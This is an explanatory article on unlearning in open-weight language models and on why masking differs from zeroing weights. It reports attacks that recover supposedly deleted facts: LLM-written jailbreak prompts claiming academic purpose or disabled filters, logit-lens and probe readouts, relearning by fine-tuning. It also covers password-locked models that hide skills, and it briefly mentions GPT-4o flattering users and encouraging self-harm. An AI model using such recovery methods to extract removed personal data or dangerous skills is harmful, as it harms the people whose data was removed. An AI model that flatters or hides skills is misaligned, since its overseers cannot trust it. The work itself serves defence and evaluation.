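# Recovering deleted data from open-weight models, and why setting weights to zero does not secure them

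## Removing data from a model whose weights anyone can download

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A separate rule then picks one. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training. Most models in use have billions of them. In training, an algorithm works through a large collection of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make that text more probable. An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, is one whose developer publishes the trained weights for anyone to download, run and modify. Users of a hosted service such as ChatGPT or Claude send their text to a company's servers and never receive the weights.

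Developers sometimes want to remove something from a model before they publish it, perhaps a novel whose author has objected, or someone's home address. A database operator can find the record and delete it, but a model has no such record. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, point out that even the people who train models usually cannot tell which weights hold a given piece of information. Once the model is public, the deletion also has to withstand recovery attempts by people who can inspect and change the weights.

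### How text and facts get into the weights

Much of what a model learns in training is general and does not come from any single document. For example, the model might give "cat" a higher probability than "chair" after "The dog barked at the". For some passages, though, training makes the original continuation so much more probable than any alternative that the model reproduces it word for word. Researchers call this memorisation, and they use "extraction" to mean recovering the passage from the model.

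Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured memorisation of 200 books in 14 models. They cut each book into overlapping windows of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50, and computed the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. This probability should be tiny because it is the product of 50 token probabilities; even at 90% per token, it is only about 0.5%. They counted a passage as memorised if the probability was at least 0.1%. In books published after a model was trained, only copyright notices and popular quotations reached that threshold.

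Most of the models had memorised little of most of the books, but there were large exceptions. Passages that Llama 3.1 70B had at least a 1% probability of generating covered 91% of the first *Harry Potter* novel, and those with at least a 50% probability covered 43%. The model could regenerate nearly the whole book from its first few words. For *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel that was also in the training data, passages that met the 1% threshold covered 0.38% of the book. Across the collection of pirated books that contains both novels, the same model had memorised roughly 0.6% of passages, an average that hides the differences between books.

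Repetition explains part of the difference. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) lists it among the strongest influences on memorisation, which also increases with model size and prompt length. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) reports that the effect of size is close to log-linear, although rates vary widely between model families. The repeated copies do not have to be identical. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes work in which models pieced a passage together from overlapping near-duplicates. This matters for deletion because a famous book also reaches the training data through reviews, quotations and fan sites, which remain when the book is removed.

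Facts are harder to detect in a model than passages. A model can report where someone was born in a wording that no training document used, so a search for a particular string will miss it. Extracting a text proves that it is in the weights, but as Lemley and Cooper stress, a failed extraction doesn't prove that the text is absent. Some passages never appear when the model always picks its most probable token, but do appear after repeated random sampling.

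### The feed-forward layer as a memory

There is a partial account of where such information sits. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which alternate between attention layers, where information moves from one position in the text to another, and feed-forward layers, which process each position by itself. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, noted that the feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of the weights and proposed reading them as a memory. Write x for the vector of numbers that represents the text so far. The layer consists of neurons, and neuron i has a key vector k_i and a value vector v_i. Leaving out constant (bias) terms:

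output(x) = Σ_i a_i(x) · v_i, where a_i(x) = f(k_i · x)

The product k_i · x measures how well the input matches the key. The function f turns that match into an activation a_i(x), which is how strongly the neuron fires. A common choice for f is ReLU, which sets every negative match to zero. The layer then multiplies each neuron's value vector by its activation and adds up the results.

To test this reading, Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons in each feed-forward layer, sampled 160 neurons, and collected the training texts that activated each one most strongly. Graduate students found at least one recognisable pattern for every neuron. One neuron responded to text about television shows, another to phrases that end in a range of times. The evidence on value vectors is weaker. In the upper layers, a value vector's most favoured token matched the next token of its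 neuron's top example in up to 3.5% of cases, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance.

A typical input also activated hundreds of neurons per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token was not the top token of any single neuron in it. The formula is exact, but the idea that each neuron stores one identifiable thing is an interpretation, and it fits some neurons much better than others. Later papers still use the formula. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) restates it with the bias terms included. (Sparse autoencoders are a popular tool for splitting a model's activity into readable parts.) *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hong, Zou and colleagues, 2024) shows how it extends to Llama, whose feed-forward layers have three weight matrices instead of the two in older designs. In Llama, the first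 two matrices together act as the keys.

A neuron adds nothing to the output if either its activation or its value vector is zero. These cases look the same from the output, but someone with the model file can tell them apart. Hong and colleagues found that common unlearning methods mostly change the activations and leave the contents of the value vectors in place.

### Unlearning and the retrained reference

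Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on some of its data. The data to remove is called the forget set, and the rest of the training data is the retain set. The unlearned model is compared with the retrained reference, a model trained from scratch by the same procedure on the retain set alone.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give the definition in its strict form. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so retraining does not lead to one particular model but to a probability distribution over models. If D is the full training data and F the forget set, exact unlearning requires that

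Unlearn(Train(D), F) has the same distribution as Train(D without F).

Looser versions allow a bounded distance between the two distributions.

Hardly anyone can build a reference for a large model by retraining it without the data to be removed (the forget set). *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the scale of the training data and outside auditors' lack of access to it. Yoon and colleagues suggest using a substitute, such as a copy of the model from before it was trained on the forget set, provided that the researcher states what the substitute fails to capture. Researchers can also design a test in which the reference is easy to build. In the TOFU benchmark, described in *Unlearning What Matters* (2026), they fine-tune a model on questions and answers about fictitious authors and then try to remove some of them. The model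 cannot have learned about these authors elsewhere, so building the reference takes only a second short round of training that leaves out the authors to be removed.

The retrained reference can still reproduce some text from the forget set. Cooper and colleagues ran their test on *We Were Eight Years in Power*, a book of essays, with Microsoft's Phi 4, whose training data did not include whole books in copyright. The model still reproduced four short stretches of the book. They included passages from the King James Bible and a line from Barack Obama's 2004 convention speech, which the book quotes and which are all over the internet. Phi 4 is only a loose stand-in for a retrained Llama, but the result still shows that a method that drove the probability of those passages to zero would remove too much. A model that refuses every question about the book also fails to match the reference, even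 if it scores well on forgetting.

Yoon and colleagues complain that much published research treats low accuracy on the forget set as success, without comparing the result to a reference. They would reserve "unlearning" for claims about a specific forget set and call the rest suppression, editing or refusal. They also address the objection that, in practice, people only care whether the model reveals the information. That objection has some force for a hosted service, but much less once the weights are public.

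### What a person with the file can do

A company that hosts a model can filter prompts and answers, watch for suspicious use and close accounts. It can also withdraw a release, as OpenAI did in April 2025 after outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with over three million downloads a month. Nobody can recall those copies, and users can easily switch off any filter that ships with them.

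The person who has downloaded the file can do the following:

- Read every weight, and every activation inside the model while it runs. This includes the exact probability of any passage they care to test, which takes one pass through the model and no sampling.
- Edit the weights directly, remove neurons, or merge the model with another one.
- Fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new and usually much smaller data. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps of this may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.
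- Quantize it, which means storing each weight with fewer bits, and so rounding it, to make the model smaller and cheaper to run.
- Compare the file with other versions, such as an earlier release or a sibling model. Where the relationship is unknown, researchers have reconstructed family trees of models from the weights alone.
- Try as often as they like, with nobody watching.

Several of these are routine. Hobbyists quantize models to run them on a laptop, and companies fine-tune them on their own documents, so they may reverse a deletion without meaning to. But a downloader does not necessarily have the training data or know what the developer removed. How worrying an attack is therefore depends largely on how much of the forget set it needs.

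### Verbatim text, personal facts and dangerous capabilities

People ask for very different things under the name of removal, and the retrained reference suits some of them better than others.

Comparison with a reference model works best for verbatim text. The forget set is a specific document and its copies, and the developer has succeeded if the model gives no passage a higher probability than the reference model does. The test has to include near-verbatim versions, because otherwise a model that reproduced the document with one comma changed would pass. It is less clear what the law will require. In November 2025 a court in Munich found that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of song lyrics, while a British court the same year found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of its training pictures. Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to treat a model as containing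 a copy only if the work is easy to extract. The question matters more for open weights than for a hosted model, because if the weights file contains a copy, every download makes another one.

When the data to be removed is facts about a person, it is harder to decide what belongs in the forget set. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to have their personal data erased, though lawyers still dispute how it applies to trained models. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, ask whether a request to remove someone's pictures should cover family photographs, or photographs with the person in the background. Testing is also harder. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, argue that a test must phrase the same fact in many different ways and also check the far larger set of facts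 that should survive. Removal succeeds if the model answers questions about the person no better than the reference does, but that may still fall short of what the person wanted. Bogen and colleagues describe a model that never saw someone's records yet infers their state of health from data on similar people and a few details in the prompt, which retraining would not prevent.

A dangerous capability may have no definite forget set. It can draw on textbooks, forum posts and general reasoning skill, most of which are harmless individually. The usual benchmark, WMDP, consists of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, and a lower score counts as progress. Yoon and colleagues show what such scores can miss with a harmless case, in which a developer trains a model on worked mathematics solutions without permission and then has to remove them. The removal has worked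 only if the model solves new problems no better than a model that never saw the solutions. Failure on the original problems is weak evidence of this.

For dangerous skills, even matching a model retrained without the forget set can be too weak a test. If the remaining data are enough to teach the skill, the retrained model has it too, and deleting the forget set perfectly does not reduce the danger. The developer needs the model to lack the skill, whatever data taught it. When someone has the weights, a sensible standard is that recovering the skill should take about as much effort as teaching it to a model that never had it.

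## Three meanings of "deleted": silenced, unreachable and absent

A developer who says that a fact has been deleted from a model may mean any of three things. For example, a model's training data might include a biography of an invented novelist, and the developer might want to remove the fact that the novelist's father was a florist.

- The fact is *silenced* if the model does not state it when people ask in ordinary ways.
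- It is *unreachable* if no prompt can draw it out of the published model although the file still holds it, in a part that has no effect on the output.
- It is *absent* if the file holds no more of it than the retrained reference would.

The last definition depends on what it means for a file to hold some amount of a fact. One way to make this exact is to imagine every possible procedure A that takes a model file and returns a guess at the father's occupation. A may prompt the model, read its activations, rewrite its weights or train it further, and it may use any outside knowledge except the answer itself. The fact is absent if, for every such A,

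Pr[A guesses right from the unlearned model] ≤ Pr[A guesses right from the retrained reference] + τ,

where τ is a small tolerance. The looser definitions of unlearning in the previous section also bound the distance from the retrained reference, but Yoon and colleagues let the researcher measure that distance either between the models' weights or between their outputs. The choice matters, because the distance between outputs can be zero while the fact is still in the file.

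The feed-forward neurons from the previous section show how the three states differ. Suppose, unrealistically, that a single neuron supplies the word "florist". Its key vector matches questions about the father, and its value vector raises the probability of that word. If the developer trains the model to reply "I don't know" to such questions, the neuron may still fire, and an unusual phrasing may still elicit the answer. If the developer instead overwrites the key vector with zeros, the neuron never fires (leaving aside bias terms), and no prompt can recover the answer. But the value vector is still in the file, so a downloader can check which word it makes more likely, or write in a new key vector.

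For a hosted model, an unreachable fact is about as safe as an absent one, because users can only send prompts. Once the weights are public, a fact is safe only if it is absent. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) also distinguishes three levels, but its middle level is knowledge that unlearning has weakened without removing. An unreachable fact need not be weakened, and in the example the value vector is unchanged.

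### Passwords, inferences and refusals

Suppose a developer trains a model to answer questions about the novelist only if the prompt contains a long secret password. Without the password, it answers like a model that never saw the biography. This case came up in discussion of a test by Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger, who fine-tune an unlearned model on some of the supposedly removed facts to see whether the others come back. If the developer could make the password requirement withstand fine-tuning, the model would pass the test with all the facts still in its weights.

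The fact about the father is silenced in such a model, but it is not unreachable, because one prompt reaches it. It is not absent either, because a procedure that uses the password succeeds on this model and fails on the reference. The definition of absence covers every possible procedure, not just the ones a tester has tried, so this holds even though nobody outside the company knows the password. Ordinary locks are much easier to open. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) found that fine-tuning on a few good answers, without the password, was often enough to restore a locked skill.

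A correct answer can also be misleading, because the model may have inferred it from facts outside the forget set. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) gives the example of Bridgewater Township in New Jersey, which lies in Somerset County. After unlearning, the model was much less certain of this, but it still had two related facts that together make the answer likely: Bridgewater borders Bernardsville, and Bernardsville is in Somerset County. If the forget set contains only the documents that state Bridgewater's county, the retrained reference can draw the same inference and will often answer correctly, so the test has to compare the two models. If both name the right county in 60% of attempts, the test has found no evidence that the forget set still influences the unlearned model. If the unlearned model does so in 90% of attempts and the reference in 60%, some of that influence probably remains.

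*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) proposes a stricter goal, "deep unlearning", in which the remaining facts must not imply the deleted one. This may be closer to what someone wants when they ask a developer to remove their address. However, it goes beyond absence, because the developer must also remove facts that the retrained reference would keep.

A refusal can reveal that the developer removed something about a person, even if the removed fact, such as the father's occupation, is absent from the model. Language models often make something up about a person who was not in their training data. If a model invents a career for each of a hundred made-up novelists but refuses to discuss the next novelist it is asked about, the refusal suggests that this name was in the forget set. That may itself be sensitive for someone who asked for the removal on privacy grounds.

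### What came back from prompts alone

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, tested how durable silencing is. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on the TOFU benchmark, which has 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 fictional authors. They then used six unlearning methods to remove two, ten or twenty of the authors.

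Two of the methods do not change the weights. ICUL puts examples with wrong answers into the prompt, and SPUL adds a learned set of vectors to the input. Anyone who downloads the model can leave these out. The other four methods change the weights. NPO penalises the original answers, SimNPO is a simpler version of NPO, and AltPO also rewards plausible alternative answers. RMU pushes the model's internal activations for forget-set text in a random direction.

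The benchmark's main score, forget quality, compares the unlearned model with the retrained reference. It uses the probability each model gives to right answers relative to wrong ones, and a statistical test checks whether the two sets of results differ. A score near 1 means the test found no difference. The table gives results for two forgotten authors, who account for only 40 questions, and a test on so few can miss a fairly large difference.

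| Method | What it changes | Forget quality | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | Weights | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | Weights | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | Weights | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | Weights | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| ICUL | Input | 0.405 | Not attacked |
| SPUL | Input | 0.266 | Not attacked |

With twenty authors to forget, the scores of ICUL and SPUL fell below 0.01, while those of NPO, SimNPO and AltPO stayed above 0.94. Gupta and colleagues therefore attacked only the four methods that change the weights. A second language model wrote the attack prompts and rewrote the ones that failed. The eight kinds of prompt included claims of an academic purpose, statements that the model's filters were off, and the start of an encyclopedia entry for the model to complete. The researchers tried each kind on all 40 questions. A third model scored every reply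 from 0 to 1 for how much of the right answer it contained, and the researchers counted any score above 0.2 as a success.

The SimNPO model was almost indistinguishable from the reference by forget quality, yet three-quarters of the attacks on it succeeded. Some of the recovered answers are too specific to be guesses. When a prompt asked how his parents' professions had influenced the writing of Nikolai Abilov, a fictional author, the NPO model reproduced a full sentence from its training data about his father's artistic skills and his mother's sociological expertise. The researchers also translated the questions into seven other languages and asked them without any tricks. Only 2.95% of those replies leaked anything, by a different measure, so a tester who had run only this test might have concluded that the facts were gone.

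The attack percentages are less reliable than they look. Gupta and colleagues give no attack rate for a model that was never trained on the two authors, and some of the answers are easy to guess. Their main example is the birthplace of another invented author, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which the SimNPO model correctly gave as Kuwait City. The scoring model also made mistakes. A person who checked ten of its decisions agreed with seven. In one of the other three, it counted the unlearned model's reply as a leak even though the reply gave the jobs of Al-Kuwaiti's father and mother as architect and journalist instead of florist and game developer.

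So an attack success rate of 75% does not mean that 75% of the information survived. But the answers the attackers actually recovered are a lower bound on what a downloader could recover, because the attackers used only prompts. Someone with the weights file can also read activations and change weights.

### Answers in the middle layers

Patil, Hase and Bansal (2024) had already shown, in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, what someone can gain by reading the activations. They worked mainly with GPT-J, an older open-weight model. They used ROME, which edits the weights of one feed-forward layer, to delete single facts, such as the country where the Autonomous University of Madrid is located. Then they looked for the answer in the layers before the last.

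Normally, a transformer multiplies the vector from its last layer by an output matrix W to get a score for each token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Patil and colleagues applied the same matrix to the vector h_ℓ from an earlier layer ℓ, a trick known as the logit lens:

p_ℓ = softmax(W · h_ℓ)

In the Madrid example, "Spain" was among the most probable tokens in the middle layers but no longer in the final one. The researchers collected likely tokens from several layers, up to 20 in total, and counted the attack as successful if the deleted answer was among them. They also tried selecting the tokens whose probability changed most from one layer to the next. Allowing 20 guesses is reasonable because an attacker who wants someone's phone number can try 20 numbers.

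Attackers recovered up to 38% of the deleted facts with 20 guesses, and 18% with a single guess. They recovered 89% with 20 guesses when a related editing method and a different set of questions were used. Rephrasing the question, without looking inside the model, brought back 29%, so a good part of what the edits had "deleted" was only silenced. The best defence extended the edit to the middle layers so that those layers favoured no particular token. This reduced the recovery rate from 38% to 2.4%, but rephrasing still worked 28% of the time.

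Some of these recoveries may be inferences. A model that was never trained on text about the university could well have "Spain" among its 20 most likely tokens after "Madrid".

Newer unlearning methods leave similar traces. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (a different paper from the one with the Bridgewater example), Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained a new output matrix for each layer instead of reusing the model's own. One question, based on news articles, was what year the comedian Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. The correct answer is 2005. A model unlearned with NPO gave 2004 and one unlearned with SimNPO gave 2000, but for both models the matrix trained on the layer three before the last gave 2005.

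This attack requires much more of the forget set. The researchers trained each matrix on 80% of the forget-set questions and tested it on the other 20%, so an attacker would need to already have most of what the developer removed. They also compared the hidden layers mainly with the model's own output. Finding out how many recovered answers were good guesses would require training the same matrices on a reference model retrained without the forget set.

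Their results also show the risk of relying on a single probe (a small model trained to read information from activations). In earlier work, RMU looked safe when a probe tried to answer multiple-choice questions. But when Reisizadeh and colleagues trained probes to write out full answers, RMU leaked more than the other methods they tested on the same biology benchmark.

### Why output scores cannot prove forgetting

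These experiments all test particular methods. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that no score based on outputs alone can settle whether a method, even a better one, has deleted the data. The proof constructs a counterexample, which runs roughly as follows in the notation of the feed-forward formula.

1. Let f be the original model, and let g be any model with a perfect score, such as the retrained reference itself.
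2. Copy the hidden neurons of f into g, along with whatever feeds into them, and give each copied neuron a value vector of zero. Call the result g̃.
3. For every input x, the copied neurons have activations a_j(x), but they add nothing to the output: g̃(x) = g(x) + Σ_j a_j(x) · 0 = g(x).
4. Any score that depends only on outputs is therefore the same for g̃ and g. This includes accuracy on the forget set, attacks that use a model's replies to work out what was in its training data, and even the distance from the retrained reference's outputs.
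5. The activations of f are all still there inside g̃. Anyone who trains a probe on them can recover whatever they could have recovered from f in the same way.

The information is absent from g and merely unreachable in g̃, and no prompt can tell the two apart.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tried a practical version with small networks that recognise handwritten digits. They used 14 methods to make a network forget the digit 3, one of which was to delete the output for "3". Nearly all the methods, including that one, cut accuracy on 3s to 0.6% or less, even though deleting the output changed nothing in the earlier layers. The researchers then trained five networks without any 3s and found that a probe could still partly recover the class, because a 3 resembles other digits. They therefore compared each method with the range of results from these retrained networks rather than with zero.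 None of the approximate methods fell within that range on every probe. Some left more of the digit in the hidden layers than retraining would have, and others left less. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) made a similar comparison with a population of retrained models and found that output tests can systematically overestimate forgetting.

Reisizadeh and colleagues reach a related result for language models. Suppose the value of a fact shifts the last hidden vector along some direction v. If multiplying v by the output matrix W adds the same amount to every token's score, softmax cancels the shift and the output stays the same. Let ε measure how far W is from meeting this condition, and let μ be the average shift for each value of the fact. Then the next token carries at most ε² · Var(μ) of information about the fact. Their lower bound on the information in the hidden vector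 does not depend on ε. An unlearning method can therefore reduce the information in the next token to zero by changing only W, without changing the information in the hidden vector. The result assumes that the other variation in the hidden vector is random noise, independent of the prompt and the fact, which is at best an approximation.

Both arguments show that a model with clean outputs can still contain the information, but not that real training produces such models. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence that it does in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a small language model on English and Korean, and a reference model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the reference until their outputs were nearly identical on text in both languages. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster.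 As a control, they had also trained a third model from random weights to imitate the reference, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the reference did. All three models had almost the same outputs before fine-tuning, so the bilingual model's extra speed must have come from what was left in its weights.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues' proof assumes that the network has room for the copied neurons, that the tester sees only outputs, and that the tester knows nothing about how the developer made the model. Someone with the file could notice a block of neurons whose value vectors are all zero, though information can also be hidden less conspicuously. If the developer can demonstrate that they trained the model from scratch without the forget set, the tester does not need the outputs to confirm the deletion. Even under the proof's assumptions, outputs can show that a deletion has failed, as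 the sentence about Abilov's parents did, but they cannot show that one has succeeded.

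## The argument for setting stored values to zero

Suppose a developer knows which neurons supply the word "florist" and wants to disable them. The developer can mask the neurons, so that the software multiplies their activations by zero whenever the model runs but leaves their weights in the file. Or the developer can zero the neurons, which permanently overwrites their weights with zeros. The model answers every prompt the same way in both cases, so the choice only matters if someone else gets the file.

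The argument for zeroing before an open release runs as follows:

1. A mask is an instruction to the software that runs the model. It does not change any weight.
2. Whoever runs the software decides which instructions it follows. Once the weights are public, that can be anyone.
3. A downloader can therefore leave the mask out, and the neurons will work as they did before.
4. A weight that the developer has overwritten with zero no longer contains its old value, and no change to the software can bring that value back.
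5. So a developer who wants to remove what certain neurons hold has to overwrite their weights before publishing the file.

A downloader can clearly remove a mask, but overwriting weights destroys only the values it replaces. The fact survives if training also stored it in other neurons or if an older copy of the file is in circulation. The argument therefore shows that masking is not enough for an open release, but it doesn't show that zeroing is enough. It also doesn't depend on using zeros, since random numbers would destroy the old values just as well, and so would cutting the neurons out of the weight matrices. Zeros are convenient because the neuron then adds nothing to the output and the matrices keep their shape.

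A developer can also publish masked weights by accident. Paganini's *Pruning Tutorial* demonstrates the pruning tools in PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks. Pruning means setting some of a network's weights to zero, often to make it smaller. The tutorial prunes a random 30% of the weights in one layer, including one with the value 0.1728. Anyone who then prints the layer's weights sees a zero in that place. But PyTorch keeps the original weights under another name, along with a mask of ones and zeros, and writes both to the file when the developer saves the model. To discard the originals, the developer has to call another function, "remove", which makes the pruning permanent, although its name suggests that it would undo it.

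### Giving memorised text a known place

The argument assumes that the developer knows which neurons to overwrite. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) showed in *Memorization Sinks* that these neurons are hard to find after training. They trained a model of about 344 million weights on 20,000 short stories, plus another 100 repeated 128 times so that the model would memorise them. They then used two existing methods to find the neurons responsible for the repeated stories, and switched those neurons off. Both methods removed only part of the memorisation and made the model worse at predicting new stories. One worked much better when the memorised text included strings of random tokens. A likely reason is that a memorised story in ordinary English relies on some of the same neurons as the general ability to write English.

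They also tried to force the separation during training by letting the repeated stories change one set of neurons and all other text change the rest. The resulting model was worse at predicting new stories than a normally trained one. Removing the neurons reserved for the repeated stories made it even worse, because the other neurons had come to depend on them.

In the design that worked better, training on any document can change a shared set of neurons. Each document also has a fixed, random subset of a pool of sink neurons, and the rest of the pool is inactive while the model trains on that document. There are far fewer sinks than documents, so the subsets overlap. In the experiment with the stories, 30% of the neurons were sinks, and each story used 30% of those.

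Nothing forces the details of a story into its sinks, but they tend to collect there because the sinks suffer less interference. Suppose a passage comes up k times in N training steps. Each time, training raises the score of the correct next word, and the steps on other text in between partly undo this. If a sink is active in only a fraction p of those other steps, then roughly

score from the shared neurons ≈ gain · k − loss · (N − k)

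score from the sinks ≈ gain · k − loss · p · (N − k)

The theorem gives bounds rather than equations, and it covers a single simplified layer in which only the value vectors change. Once the sinks predict the passage well, little error is left to correct, so training does little to store the passage in the shared neurons. In the experiment, the shared neurons seemed to learn some of the repeated stories early in training and later to lose part of what they had learned.

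Ghosal and colleagues estimated how much of the memorised text was stored in the sinks by measuring the loss, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. An ordinarily trained model had a loss near zero on the repeated stories. With all the sinks switched off, the new model's loss on them was about two-thirds that of a model that had not memorised them. The researchers also trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, mostly on a large general collection of text. In these models, switching off the sinks closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones. That is a large effect, but up to half of the gap remained.

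The design also relies on copies of a document using the same sinks. It still worked when 10% of the repetitions used the wrong sinks, but much less well at 50%. In the larger models, sinks were chosen using a hash of the document's tokens (a number computed from the exact text), so a copy with one changed word would normally get different sinks. The researchers did not test whether an adversary could still extract the memorised stories.

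Every evaluation was run with all the sinks removed. A developer willing to remove them all can set the whole pool to zero before release, but this removes the details of every document, including those the developer would like to keep.

### Natively unlearnable models

In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) adapted the design so that a developer can remove one source and keep the others. They call the resulting models NULLs. A source can be an article, a publisher or a group of related documents, but the developer has to decide which before training.

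In their Wikipedia model, each article is a source. Every feed-forward layer has 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 sinks, and each article uses 100 of the sinks. A pseudo-random number generator chooses them, with the article's title as its seed. The same seed always produces the same choice, so nobody has to store a list. Let m_j(s) be 1 if sink j belongs to source s, and 0 otherwise. The layer then computes

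output(x, s) = Σ_i a_i(x) · v_i + Σ_j m_j(s) · a_j(x) · v_j

where i runs over the shared neurons and j over the sinks. Two articles have on average only 100 · 100 / 8,000 = 1.25 sinks in common in each layer. But Wikipedia has about six million articles, so each sink belongs to roughly 75,000 of them.

When someone uses the model, it compares the prompt with a stored vector for each source and switches on the sinks of the closest match. To unlearn an article, the developer stops the software from applying that article's mask, which requires no further training and changes no weights.

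The Wikipedia model has a billion weights, and the researchers trained it on seven passes through the encyclopedia. They turned sentences from the articles into fill-in-the-blank questions and wrote plausible wrong answers for each. Their measure was the truth ratio:

truth ratio = probability of the correct answer / average probability of the wrong answers

They adjusted the probabilities for answer length and counted the model as recalling a fact if the ratio was above 1. To test unlearning, they switched off the article's own sinks and switched on those of the most similar other article.

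Setting the stored values to zero made little difference for 200 facts that appear in several articles. For 200 facts that appear in only one article, the truth ratio mostly fell to nearly zero. The unlearned model still got some of these right, but so did a model retrained without the articles, so those facts can be inferred from other text. On average, the unlearned model closely matched the retrained one. Two methods that change the weights after training did worse. NPO and gradient ascent (which trains the model to make the unwanted text less probable) damaged facts from related articles about as fast as they removed the target facts.

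The design did not seem to reduce the model's general capability. The model averaged 56.0% on four standard benchmarks, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary transformer of the same size. Both models are small by current standards, and the researchers did not test larger ones.

A second experiment removed something much bigger, the seven *Harry Potter* books. The researchers sorted a collection of web text into 5,000 clusters by topic and added the books as a cluster of their own. They trained one model with a billion weights on both and a reference model on the web text alone. With the *Harry Potter* sinks off, the first model predicted the text of the books about as well as the reference did and scored about the same on 200 questions about them. When the researchers gave it the opening words of the first book, it continued with a passage about a city council, whereas with the sinks on it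 mentioned Hogwarts and Madame Maxime.

They also tried two attacks. In one, a program searched for prompts that would make the model reproduce passages from the books. The attacker must already have the passages, so this tests for hidden memorisation rather than providing a way to obtain the text. The score is the length of the passage divided by the length of the shortest prompt that produces it. A high score suggests most of the passage came from the weights. The model with its sinks off scored about the same as the reference.

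The other was a relearning attack, in which the researchers fine-tuned the model on part of the books and measured its loss on the rest. The model with its sinks off learned at about the same pace as the reference model, which had never been trained on the books. By contrast, fine-tuning an ordinary transformer undid NPO's unlearning within ten steps.

### Why the tests do not cover a masked release

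These tests all masked the sinks. Ghosal and colleagues mention that a developer could zero them permanently, but they do not test this in the main experiments or the appendix. The prompting attack could not switch the *Harry Potter* sinks back on, and in the relearning attack they stayed off during fine-tuning, but someone who has downloaded the model does not have to keep them off.

A downloader needs the title of the deleted article and the generator that chose its sinks to undo the masking, but none of the article's text. Turning on the right sinks restores the model exactly as it was before the deletion. A masked article is therefore still in the file, even if prompts cannot reach it.

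A developer could use secret seeds instead of titles and publish only the masks of the remaining articles. The deleted article's mask would then work like the secret password in the previous section. The article's sinks would still be in the file with all their weights. Someone with a few sentences from the article could search for a combination of sinks that makes those sentences more probable. The search might be difficult, but the developer would be relying on that difficulty to prevent recovery.

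If the developer zeroes the sinks, the reported results should mostly still hold, at least for a single deletion. In the tests, the model used its shared neurons and the sinks of the most similar other source. After zeroing, it would use the same neurons, except for the one or two sinks per layer that the two sources had in common. An attacker could switch on the deleted source's sinks, but they would add nothing. This inference from the design assumes that the shared neurons hold few of the deleted details. The close match with the reference in both attacks is some evidence for that assumption.

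### What survives in a single neuron

A developer who zeroes a neuron has to choose which of its weights to overwrite, and the choice matters. Suppose, for example, that vectors have only two numbers, f is ReLU, and a single neuron determines the answer to a question about the novelist's father.

- The question produces the input x = (2, 1).
- The neuron's key vector is k = (1, 1), so its activation is 2 · 1 + 1 · 1 = 3.
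- Its value vector is v = (1, 0), so it adds 3 · (1, 0) = (3, 0) to the output.
- The model can answer "florist", "architect" or "teacher". Their output vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1).

Multiplying (3, 0) by each word's output vector gives scores of 3, 0 and 0, which softmax turns into a 91% probability for "florist". If the neuron adds nothing, all three scores are zero and each word has a probability of 33%, which is what a user sees in every row of the table.

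| Treatment | What is left in the file | What a downloader can do |
|---|---|---|
| Mask the neuron | k = (1, 1), v = (1, 0) | Drop the mask and get "florist" at 91% |
| Zero the key | v = (1, 0) | Read "florist" from the value vector |
| Zero the value | k = (1, 1) | See which inputs activate the neuron, and retrain it quickly |
| Zero both | Nothing | Start the neuron again from random numbers |

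Zeroing only the key leaves the value vector unchanged. A downloader who doesn't know the question can still multiply that vector by the three output vectors. This gives scores of 1, 0 and 0, so "florist" ranks first, with a probability of 58%.

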